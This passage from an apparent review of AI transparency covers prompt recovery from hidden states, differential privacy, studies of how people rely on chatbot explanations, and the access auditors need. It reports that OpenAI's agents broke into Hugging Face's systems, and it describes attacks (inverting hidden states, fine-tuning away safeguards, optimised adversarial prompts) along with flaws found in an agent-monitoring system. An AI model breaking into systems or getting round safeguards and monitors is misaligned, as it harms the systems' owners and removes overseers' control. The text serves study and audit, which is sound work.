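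Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2 small. Their program adjusts a list of numbers until the model's hidden state matches the stolen one, then looks for the real token closest to that list. It recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token prompts exactly. With more steps and more candidate tokens, it recovered 97.5 percent. SIPIT was faster and more accurate in their own comparison.

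The program mostly failed on common words such as "the" and recovered words with more content almost perfectly, so a name or a diagnosis is more likely to be recovered than the words around it. An attacker would also know which results to believe, because the program can detect a mistake when the recovered text stops reproducing the stolen hidden states.

Both studies recovered short prompts exactly. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried to recover much longer prompts and accepted some errors. From the middle layer of a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights, they recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation with a token-matching score of 86.9 out of 100. Such a reconstruction may get some words wrong but would leave little doubt about what the patient had asked.

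Dong and colleagues also recovered prompts without access to the weights. The attacker sends their own texts to the model, records the resulting hidden states, and trains a second model to translate hidden states back into text. This attack scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. It works best when the attacker's texts resemble the victim's, so it might do worse on prompts about an unusual subject.

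### Storing and sharing hidden states for interpretability

One attacker Dong and colleagues consider is an auditor who receives hidden states to check a model for safety. The auditor follows the agreed procedure but keeps a copy of the hidden states and later reconstructs the prompts from it. This is awkward for people who want more outside scrutiny of models, because the auditor's access to the internals creates the risk.

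Nikolaou and colleagues think a system that stores or transmits hidden states should meet the same data-protection obligations as one that handles the prompts. The evidence supports this view for complete sets of hidden states. A company that promises to delete a conversation after 30 days but keeps the conversation's hidden states for research has arguably kept the conversation.

Interpretability research doesn't always create a new privacy risk. A company that runs a chatbot already has its users' prompts, so computing a probe's score on the same machine and discarding the hidden states adds little risk. The risk grows when the hidden states are sent to another organisation, kept longer than the prompts, or stored less securely because somebody thought they were anonymous. Researchers can often avoid it by collecting hidden states from public text. When they need real conversations, they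 can have the probe run where the conversations are already stored, so the data doesn't have to be sent to the people who built the probe.

Storing less of a model's internal data also reduces the privacy risk, but may not eliminate it. A single probe score contains far less information than a hidden state with thousands of numbers. Recovering a prompt is harder from the hidden state at one position than from the states at all positions, but the proof implies that even one state almost surely identifies the prompt. The inversion studies used hidden states, so they don't show how much of a prompt someone could recover from a list of sparse autoencoder features. But a feature that means "insulin" would reveal something even if nobody reconstructed the prompt.

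Adding noise to the hidden states is a less promising defence. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still succeeds if the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. Dong and colleagues tested four defences, including random noise and lower precision, and found that none stopped their attack without greatly reducing the model's usefulness.

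The same proof helps interpretability in one respect. If a probe fails to find a fact about the prompt in the hidden states, the fact is still there, and a better probe might find it. As with the probes discussed earlier, finding it would not prove that the model uses it.

### Differential privacy

The defences described so far work against known attacks. Differential privacy limits what any attack on the training data could achieve, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

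$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one person's record can therefore change the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a tiny allowance, $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy.

The definition also limits membership inference directly:

$$\text{share of members found} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{share of non-members flagged} + \delta$$

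With $\varepsilon = 1$ and one false alarm per thousand, an attack can expect to find at most about 0.27 percent of members. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is nearly 3,000, and the formula no longer rules out even a very successful attack. A company that advertises "differential privacy" without giving $\varepsilon$ therefore tells people very little about how well they are protected.

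The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD. At each training step, it calculates how each record would change the weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the changes and adds random noise before updating the weights. The size limit keeps any single record from having much effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

Anything later calculated from the weights alone, including a gradient explanation, has the same protection as the weights. That protection doesn't cover explanations that use the training data again, so a privately trained model could still expose a patient completely if its explanations displayed the patient's record.

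### How differential privacy changes explanations and facts

Ben Hmida and colleagues compared their own defences with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon$ from 8 to 10. Private training reduced the models' performance by 2.5 to 10 percent, whereas editing the explanations did not change the models. For all the gradient-based methods, it cut the share of members found to below 1 percent.

Private training did little or nothing to weaken the attack on some other explanation methods. With Anchors, the attack on photographs in 100 classes found 43 percent of members before private training and 62 percent after it. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 is too weak a guarantee to rule out such a result. But the result also fits the suspicion that the attack was partly detecting a difference between two kinds of image, which private training would not remove.

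Private training made most of the explanations more stable. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect the answer most, changed 46 to 63 percent less when the researchers altered the image slightly. Integrated gradients became 10 to 24 percent less stable on photographs and 15 percent more stable on traffic signs. These figures measure only stability, so they don't show whether noise in training made the model's behaviour smoother and easier to explain or blurred the reasons behind its answers.

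Researchers can also add the noise when they calculate the explanation. Patel and colleagues designed a method that does this and aims to keep explanations accurate while using as little as possible of the "privacy budget", the total $\varepsilon$ the developer will allow. Ben Hmida and colleagues credit the method with accurate explanations, but also cite it as evidence that differential privacy makes explanations less faithful. Both can be true, because the loss depends on how much noise the developer adds. Each explanation that draws on private data uses some of the budget, so a service can't give unlimited explanations with the same guarantee.

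The definition also makes it hard for a language model to learn rare facts, because a private training procedure can't distinguish a secret that appears in one document from a useful fact that appears in one document. If a village clinic's opening hours are on a single web page, a model trained to protect that page can hardly learn them. Information in $k$ documents is less strictly limited, because together they can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to roughly $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the maximum factor is about 1.1 for one document and 148 for 50 documents. We should therefore expect private training to damage rare facts first and leave widely repeated ones largely intact.

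This also means the guarantee protects documents, which may not be what people care about. Someone whose home address appears on 50 pages has much less protection than someone whose address appears on one. To protect a person fully, the developer would have to treat everything about that person as one record, which is hard with text from the web.

### Where transparency protects people

Some kinds of transparency help people protect their privacy. If a developer publishes its training data, as those of OLMo and Apertus largely do, a person can search it for their own name or address and get a definite answer. With a closed model, they would have to rely on membership inference, which is often wrong and few people could carry out. A person who finds their details can ask the developer to leave them out of the next model. But everyone else can search the data too, and publishing it exposes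 the developer to lawsuits.

Tracing a model's answers to its training data is safer when only the developer can do it than when the public can. Shokri and colleagues found that a few unusual records, especially mislabelled ones, strongly influenced many of the model's answers. An attacker can exploit this, but an engineer can use a list of these influential records to find ones that are wrong or that the model has memorised. If a chatbot produces what looks like a real telephone number, its developer can search the training data for the number and, if it is there, remove it before training again.

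Developers can also use membership inference to test their own models before release. If an attack succeeds, they know the model has memorised too much and can train it for fewer passes, remove repeated text or add differential privacy. Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that developers should test separately for extraction. In their experiment, the passages easiest to identify as training data were still almost impossible to extract from the model.

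## Whether seeing the reasoning leads people to trust the right answers

Explanations can take extra computing power and expose private data, so it matters whether they help the people who read them. A patient who can see a chatbot's reasoning might follow its good advice and notice the bad. Or the reasoning might just make the patient more willing to follow any of its advice.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

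Trust is a feeling, which researchers usually measure by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust the AI system's outputs". Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an answer or acting on it. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so researchers can measure it only if they know which answers are right.

People can report more trust without getting better at judging answers. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts that explained a model's output, with and without accompanying text written by a language model. The text raised their ratings of understanding and trust, and nearly all the rise in trust went along with the rise in perceived understanding. These are ratings, so we don't know whether people understood more or whether the charts deserved their trust. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu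 and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations of AI-written headlines raised trust only when people could compare several responses. People who saw one response at a time trusted the deceptive ones as much as the others.

Suppose a fraction $r$ of a model's answers are right, and a person accepts a fraction $a$ of the right answers and $b$ of the wrong ones. The share of answers that the person judges correctly is

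$$r\,a + (1-r)(1-b)$$

If an explanation raises both $a$ and $b$ by the same amount $d$, this share changes by $(2r-1)\,d$. When the model is right half the time, the share stays the same, because people accept one extra wrong answer for every extra right one. When the model is right 90 percent of the time, a 10-point rise in acceptance raises the share by 8 points even though people have become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accepting every answer would raise it further.

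The gap $a-b$ is therefore a better measure of what an explanation adds. It is zero for someone who accepts everything and for someone who accepts answers at random. But it doesn't account for which mistakes matter more. For example, accepting one wrong drug dose may do more harm than needlessly checking fifty right ones.

### A test with hard science problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured both kinds of acceptance at Arizona State University in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew some science but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants decided whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each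 correct decision.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, and arguments both for and against the answer. Another model wrote the last two kinds of explanation afterwards, without information about how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer.

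The paper reports how many right answers people accepted and how accurate their judgments were. Since half the answers were wrong, we can calculate the share of wrong answers people accepted from these two figures.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 |
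| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The abstract describes traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and claims that they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The figures don't support this for traces. Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. A second, slightly different set of figures in the paper shows no rise in acceptance of wrong answers (54.2 percent with the answer alone and 54.0 percent with the trace). The one-sided explanation fits the claim better, but it also raised acceptance more for right answers (14 points) than for wrong ones (5 points).

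Palod and colleagues also write that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their results, false trust was lower with the trace (41.9 percent) and the one-sided explanation (43.9 percent) than with the answer alone (47.3 percent). It was lowest, at 40.9 percent, with arguments for and against the answer.

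According to the abstract, only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to distinguish right from wrong answers. Yet people who saw the trace judged just as many answers correctly, 60.4 percent in both cases, though they made different mistakes. If the same acceptance rates held for a model that was right 90 percent of the time, people with the trace would judge about 73 answers in 100 correctly, and people with the two-sided arguments about 66. But people with the trace would also accept more wrong answers, 5.5 compared with 4.7. A student checking homework might prefer the trace, while a pharmacist might reasonably do more needless checking to avoid a few more errors.

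### How certain these results are

Each percentage in the table rests on about 100 judgments. Even if we treat every judgment as independent, which understates the uncertainty because each person made eight, the trace's effect on accepting right answers could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. Its effect on accepting wrong answers could be a fall or a rise of up to about 14 points. The study is too small to rule out the harm that the abstract describes.

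Palod and colleagues' main significance tests compare each of the other conditions with the two-sided arguments, allowing for differences between participants and between problems. Two of the 12 comparisons of accuracy and acceptance were significant. People who saw only the answer had 28 percent lower odds of judging it correctly (p = 0.032), and people who saw a one-sided explanation had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017). People who saw the trace did not differ significantly from those who saw the two-sided arguments in accuracy (p = 0.93), in acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.14) or in acceptance of right ones (p = 0.07).

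Testing the claim about traces requires comparing the trace with the answer alone, which none of these tests does. The two significant results are also fragile, since a dozen tests can easily produce one significant result by chance. In a simpler comparison in the same paper, two-sided arguments had an advantage of 7.3 points over the answer alone, with a range from −2.6 to 17.0.

The evidence is stronger that people misjudge which explanations help them. Participants said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said the same of the trace in only 56.5 percent of cases. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent of them correctly. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36 percent of the answers but judged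 67 percent of them correctly.

A confusing trace may have been a useful warning. The paper's figures imply that about 56 percent of answers were wrong when people found the trace unhelpful, against 45 percent when they found it helpful. A summary that removed the confusion would also remove this warning, which could be one reason the summary produced a smaller gap than the full trace. This is only a guess, since the difference in gaps could also be due to chance.

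### When people can check the answer

Palod and colleagues chose problems that people couldn't easily check. Among participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 47 percent of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy was 59 percent with the reasoning trace and 57 percent with arguments for and against the answer. Participants who knew how to solve the problem judged correctly 80 percent of the time from the answer alone, but this group was small.

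In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual questions. The participants looked for sources and grew suspicious when an answer contradicted itself. Then, in a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Each participant saw every combination.

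Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Explanations and sources both made people more confident in their own answers, so one could not tell from confidence alone which helped them avoid mistakes.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, even compared with having no explanation. The contradictions occurred naturally in the chatbots' output, and only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, so the effect could partly reflect those particular questions. Still, it suggests that a flawed explanation can be useful if readers notice the flaw.

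The benefit of sources may depend on how good they are. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, point out that Kim and colleagues had checked the sources for quality, and that participants clicked on any of them only 22 to 28 percent of the time. A link may have helped partly because it led to a credible website. Real chatbots sometimes invent sources or cite ones that don't support the answer, and a reader who never clicks wouldn't find out.

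Warren and colleagues therefore put the evidence on the same screen as the answer. They had 208 people assess eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain, and a third saw no real explanation. Everyone could open two documents with one click each, and chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

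| Explanation | Correct verdicts used | Incorrect verdicts used | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |

The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdict (p = 0.16). The gaps are much larger than in the Arizona State study, probably because people could read the evidence and the claims needed no advanced mathematics. But "do more research" isn't the same as judging an answer wrong, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

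Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead people to follow wrong advice when evidence is available. This is plausible, but every participant had access to the evidence. To show that the evidence made the difference, the researchers would also have needed groups who saw the same explanations without it.

Participants who had an explanation checked less: 55 to 57 percent of them opened all the documents, compared with 83 percent of those without one. Checking less didn't lead to significantly worse decisions in this experiment, but it could if an explanation misrepresented the evidence in a way that only a careful reader of the documents would notice.

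People who reported more trust in the system used its verdicts more often, but the correlation was 0.43, so differences in trust accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in use. They also relied more on the explanations and less on the evidence.

### Finding mistakes in the reasoning

Someone who can't check an answer might still notice a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Park, Deng and colleagues (*Critical or Compliant?*, 2025) tested this with moral judgments, where there are few facts to look up. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, with its reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

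| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people didn't notice when a step was missing, and some of those who reported a missing step were probably guessing, since 15.5 percent also reported errors in sound reasoning. Missing steps were also the most common flaw found in untampered reasoning from six models. Even a reader who checks every sentence of a trace can't easily see what it leaves out, such as a hint that influenced the answer.

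People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Those who noticed an error gave it an average of 1.99. Trust was also strongly correlated with agreement (0.82), but it isn't clear from the study which came first. People may have trusted the reasoning because they liked the verdict, or looked harder for errors because they disliked it.

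Participants were also more likely to report an error when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps" (50.4 percent of participants) than when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious" (40.5 percent). Their ratings of trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so the drop could partly reflect fewer false alarms.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) studied layout instead of wording. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's reasoning, in six formats, on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. They used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then planted one error in some of the reasoning.

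The most popular format, which 26 percent of participants preferred, sets out a plan and then carries it out. Participants located only 57 percent of the planted errors in it and reported errors in 19 percent of its correct examples. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which 22 percent preferred, they located 95.5 percent of the errors and reported errors in 8 percent of correct examples. Breaking a problem into smaller questions was as popular as ordinary reasoning. Participants located 90.5 percent of the errors in that format, but reported errors in 21 percent of its correct examples, the highest rate.

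The study had 50 participants, so the differences in false alarms amount to only a few responses. The researchers also couldn't plant errors in the factual problems for most formats, so the rates for locating errors are based on a different mix of problems in different formats. The results are still a good reason not to choose a format just because users like it. They don't show whether any format would help people reject wrong answers, because every problem started from a correct solution.

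Together, these experiments suggest that reasoning helps most when it gives readers something they can check. A source, a contradiction or a calculation within their ability can reveal an error. Errors are much harder to spot when a fluent argument leaves out a step, especially in a difficult subject.

### Showing people what is inside the model

Almost all of this evidence concerns text that a model wrote, which may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Kim and colleagues define an explanation as support for an answer, whether or not it describes the model's computation. So these experiments can't show whether people would make better decisions if they saw a faithful account of the model's internals.

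A few researchers have shown people measurements of a chatbot's hidden states. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) showed them to people writing instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, using a circular chart that predicted how empathetic, toxic or flattering the chatbot would be. People who saw the chart trusted the chatbot more, but they didn't revise their instructions any differently. The researchers also compared people's expectations with the hidden states and found that people had misjudged 11 of 15 traits.

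The same three researchers tested an improved version in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026). To find a direction for a trait such as toxicity, they averaged a Llama model's hidden states over toxic replies and subtracted the average over respectful ones. The score for a new message is then

$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert^2}$$

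where $\mathbf{v}$ is the trait's direction and $\mathbf{a}$ is the hidden state at the last token of the user's message, just before the model replies. If $\mathbf{v}$ were (2, 0) and $\mathbf{a}$ were (3, 1), the score would be 6 divided by 4, or 1.5. The program can display the score before the chatbot has written a word.

In a randomised experiment, 246 people predicted how a chatbot would behave from its instructions, talked to it, and then rated how it had behaved. Some saw no scores, some a fixed chart of scores, and some a chart that changed during the conversation. Both charts improved people's predictions and ratings by about 0.36 standard deviations, a modest effect, and made them less overconfident. The changing chart worked better than the fixed one. This result is more useful than the earlier rise in trust, because people who saw the scores became better at judging the chatbot's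 behaviour.

The scores also have to be accurate for this to help. Karny and colleagues tested them by instructing the model to show a trait at a level from 1 to 10, and the scores followed the requested level closely. This is good evidence that the hidden states reflect the instructions, but weaker evidence that the scores match what the chatbot later writes in a long conversation, which is what a user would want to know.

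Karny and colleagues also describe TalkTuner, an interface by Chen and colleagues that shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them, such as their demographic group, and lets them change those inferences. Users reported more transparency and a better experience, but this evidence is again about how they felt.

None of these experiments measured whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. A chatbot can be polite and still give the wrong dose, so a low toxicity score wouldn't help a patient decide whether to follow its advice. Concepts closer to the subject of the answer might help more, but only if their values differ between right and wrong answers. The values of Steerling-8B's hazard concepts barely differed in Basu and colleagues' medical cases, so a nurse who saw them would have had little reason to doubt the wrong answers more than the right ones.

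## What users, developers, auditors and policymakers need to see

People in the reliance experiments only had to decide whether to accept an answer. Others have to decide whether to repair, approve or regulate a model, and they need different information. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary case that involves all of these decisions. Maria has had chest pain for fifteen minutes and asks a chatbot what to do. It replies that her symptoms don't appear to be an emergency, suggests stress or indigestion, and advises rest. Her son, a nurse, insists on driving her to hospital, where doctors treat her for a heart attack just in time.

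Maria had to decide whether to trust that reply and stay at home. The chatbot's developer has to decide what to change so that the next patient gets better advice. If the developer claims to have fixed the problem, an auditor has to check the claim. A policymaker has to work out whether one company made a mistake or the whole industry needs a rule.

### A survey of users, builders and policymakers

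Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people in 27 countries between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample included 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders (developers and product teams that put models into products) and 56 people who make or advise on AI policy. They recruited 290 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 110 through professional contacts. Most users came from Prolific and most policymakers from contacts. The paper gives Prolific as the main source of builders in one place and contacts in another.

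Participants rated how important 13 features were and reported whether the AI tool they used offered each one. People might see six of these while using a chatbot: a label marking the text as AI-written, a plain-language explanation, an indication of confidence, limits on what the tool is for, sources, and the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the chatbot). The other seven are information about training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmark results, privacy information, and recourse (a way to report or challenge a bad answer).

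The researchers put the importance ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available. For users, the averages were 81.9 for importance and 46.9 for availability, a gap of 35 points. Builders and policymakers rated the features about as important as users did but found more of them available.

| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
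| Average gap across the 13 features | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Gap for indications of confidence | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Had heard of or used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Said current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |

Training data and system prompts also had some of the largest gaps in all three groups. Most users had never heard of system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's tests and limits, even though these are a large part of what the industry offers as transparency.

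Even if Smith and colleagues had drawn their participants at random, the margin of error would be about 6 points for the users' 28 percent, 10 for the builders' 53 percent and 13 for the policymakers' 49 percent. Users therefore seem clearly less satisfied than builders, but we can't rank builders and policymakers. The sample wasn't random, either. About two thirds of participants lived in the United States or South Africa, about two thirds were under 35, and all spoke English.

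The gap scores are also hard to interpret because they subtract a percentage of people from an average rating. They leave out anyone who didn't know whether a feature was available, which was 121 of the 400 participants for independent audits. Smith and colleagues see the smaller gaps among builders as a sign of who has the power to shape these features. Builders may also know where to look, which is how the researchers explain the difference for privacy information.

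### What would have helped Maria

The users in the survey also considered a question to a chatbot about a headache that had lasted four hours, and picked the three features they would find most useful. Sources were picked by 74 percent, an explanation by 66 percent, limits on use by 44 percent and confidence by 39 percent. Only 12 percent of the same people had picked limits on use for a question about the location of the magnetic North Pole.

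A stated limit on the chatbot's use would probably have helped Maria most. "Don't use this chatbot for chest pain, call an ambulance" is good advice whether or not the chatbot has understood her symptoms, and the developer can write it without knowing anything about the model's internals. A link to a page about heart attacks could have exposed the mistake, but only if she opened it. People in the earlier experiments often didn't click on sources.

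The explanation, which was the users' second choice, is more of a problem because a chatbot can easily write one but nobody can yet guarantee that it's true. For the headache question, the sample explanation was that the chatbot had reviewed medical articles and health websites. This would reassure users, but it would be false for a chatbot that answers from its weights alone, because such a chatbot hasn't reviewed anything.

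The sample confidence label, "96% confident", is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 96 of every 100 answers with that label are right. If only 80 are right, Maria might be safer without it. A developer can measure calibration on questions with known answers, but a chatbot could be well calibrated on health questions in general and badly calibrated on chest pain. Patients would need to know that somebody had tested the label on cases like theirs.

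Only 8 percent of users picked recourse and 4 percent picked independent audits. Patients may still need both, since participants were imagining a question they had just asked, before anything had gone wrong. After her heart attack, Maria would want someone to keep a record of the conversation, investigate it and tell her what they found.

### What the developer needs to find out

The chatbot's reply could have several causes, and each needs a different fix. The system prompt may include an instruction to avoid alarming people. A filter may have removed a warning that the model wrote. Or the model may have learned from its training text that chest pain in someone like Maria usually means stress.

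The developer's engineers can check some of these possible causes without reading hidden states. They can resend Maria's message with a different system prompt, with the filters switched off, or with her age and sex changed. If one of these changes produces the right advice, that change points to a likely cause. If none does, the cause is probably in the weights, and the engineers have to decide whether to look for it there or train the model on more examples of chest pain.

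Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that training on more examples is quicker but can miss the underlying problem. A model might learn to react to the phrase "chest pain" but still reassure people who write that their chest feels tight. If engineers understood the internal cause, they could predict which other messages the model would mishandle. But finding the relevant information inside a model doesn't guarantee that engineers can fix the problem, as Basu and colleagues' attempts to correct missed medical hazards showed.

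The survey doesn't measure how much builders want this kind of understanding, because none of its 13 features was access to weights or hidden states. When Smith and colleagues asked builders to choose a model for a customer chatbot, 77 percent picked at least one feature related to documentation or oversight, compared with 56 percent for the question about the North Pole. Many companies also build on a model they can't open. A clinic that rents its chatbot is in a similar position and has to judge the supplier by its record.

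In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, analyse internal signals during its training runs and look for problems that ordinary monitoring misses. The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The arrangement is closer to hiring a specialist than to being audited, though it may well help OpenAI fix its models.

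### What auditors can test with each kind of access

An auditor may have much less access to a model than its developer has. Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access, which would allow different checks in Maria's case.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it could reveal about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and replies | How often it sends people with chest pain to emergency care |
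| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as token probabilities | How close it came to giving different advice |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the internals, without being able to copy the weights | Whether its hidden states distinguish the emergencies it misses |
| White-box | The weights themselves, hidden states and further training | The same, with the freedom to work on a copy |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Whether the developer already knew about similar failures |

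Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. The auditor also has to guess which prompts to try. With access to the weights, a program can calculate which changes to a prompt will probably make a harmful reply more likely, and try those first. Some of the prompts found this way look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them.

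Auditors who can train the model further can also look for abilities that its developer has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid most of a model's safeguards. Auditors can also save time by using training records and internal tests to decide where to look. If the people who wrote a chatbot's training examples were all young and healthy, an auditor would know to test it on questions from older patients.

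One of their examples is less convincing. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. If a classifier couldn't tell from the hidden states which kind of user was writing, that would be good evidence that the chatbot doesn't. But Nikolaou and colleagues' later proof implies that a good enough classifier could practically always find this information, whether or not the model uses it.

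*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for auditing with queries because they are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves in practice. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but does not settle when auditors need more access.

What an auditor needs to see depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims that the chatbot sends 99 percent of people with chest pain to emergency care, an auditor can test this with a few thousand queries, which is more direct than reading the weights. If the developer claims to have removed the cause of Maria's bad advice, the auditor needs the internals, and if it claims that nobody had complained before, the auditor needs the company's records. Casper and colleagues sensibly want auditors to publish what access they had, because "passed an audit" could describe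 any of these checks.

### How auditors can see what the public can't

Developers object that wider access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let auditors run their analyses remotely. Auditors could write and test their programs on a mock model and mock data, which they can inspect freely, before submitting the programs to run on the real ones.

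Remote access needs careful design because results that look harmless can reveal the model itself. For instance, an auditor who receives enough products of weights and neuron activity may be able to reconstruct the weights. Hidden states from real conversations can also expose patients' messages. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

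Auditors who need full access could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does on-site inspections of nuclear facilities, with inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditing offers a legal model, with confidentiality clauses, written terms for each audit and laws against conflicts of interest. AI developers could adopt the clauses and written terms immediately, but governments would have to enact and enforce the laws.

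### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 two developers began to let outsiders work inside their offices. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 12 September Amodei pledged that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month both companies and four others signed a White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

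Anthropic has given its highest level of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had already reviewed the company's risk reports. For a METR review in 2025, Anthropic supplied an unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. In May 2026 METR (2026) said the part of a later report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey of how people used the model. An outside reviewer with private information can therefore disagree with the company in public, at least when the company allows it to publish.

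Six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October. They have roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

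The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify this. Someone who doesn't know how a model's layers fit together can't fully trace how it produces an answer, so METR lacks what Casper and colleagues call white-box access, however much of the company's risk work it can see.

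Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews risks from biological weapons, needs approval to publish. Accenture was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, with its AI business, Faculty, leading the work. But Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie.

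OpenAI began with a three-week pilot in July and August, in which one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined its system for monitoring agents. They used OpenAI's devices, and staff accompanied them on site. They found several weaknesses and gave the company a 61-page report, but had agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't reveal what OpenAI had redacted, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

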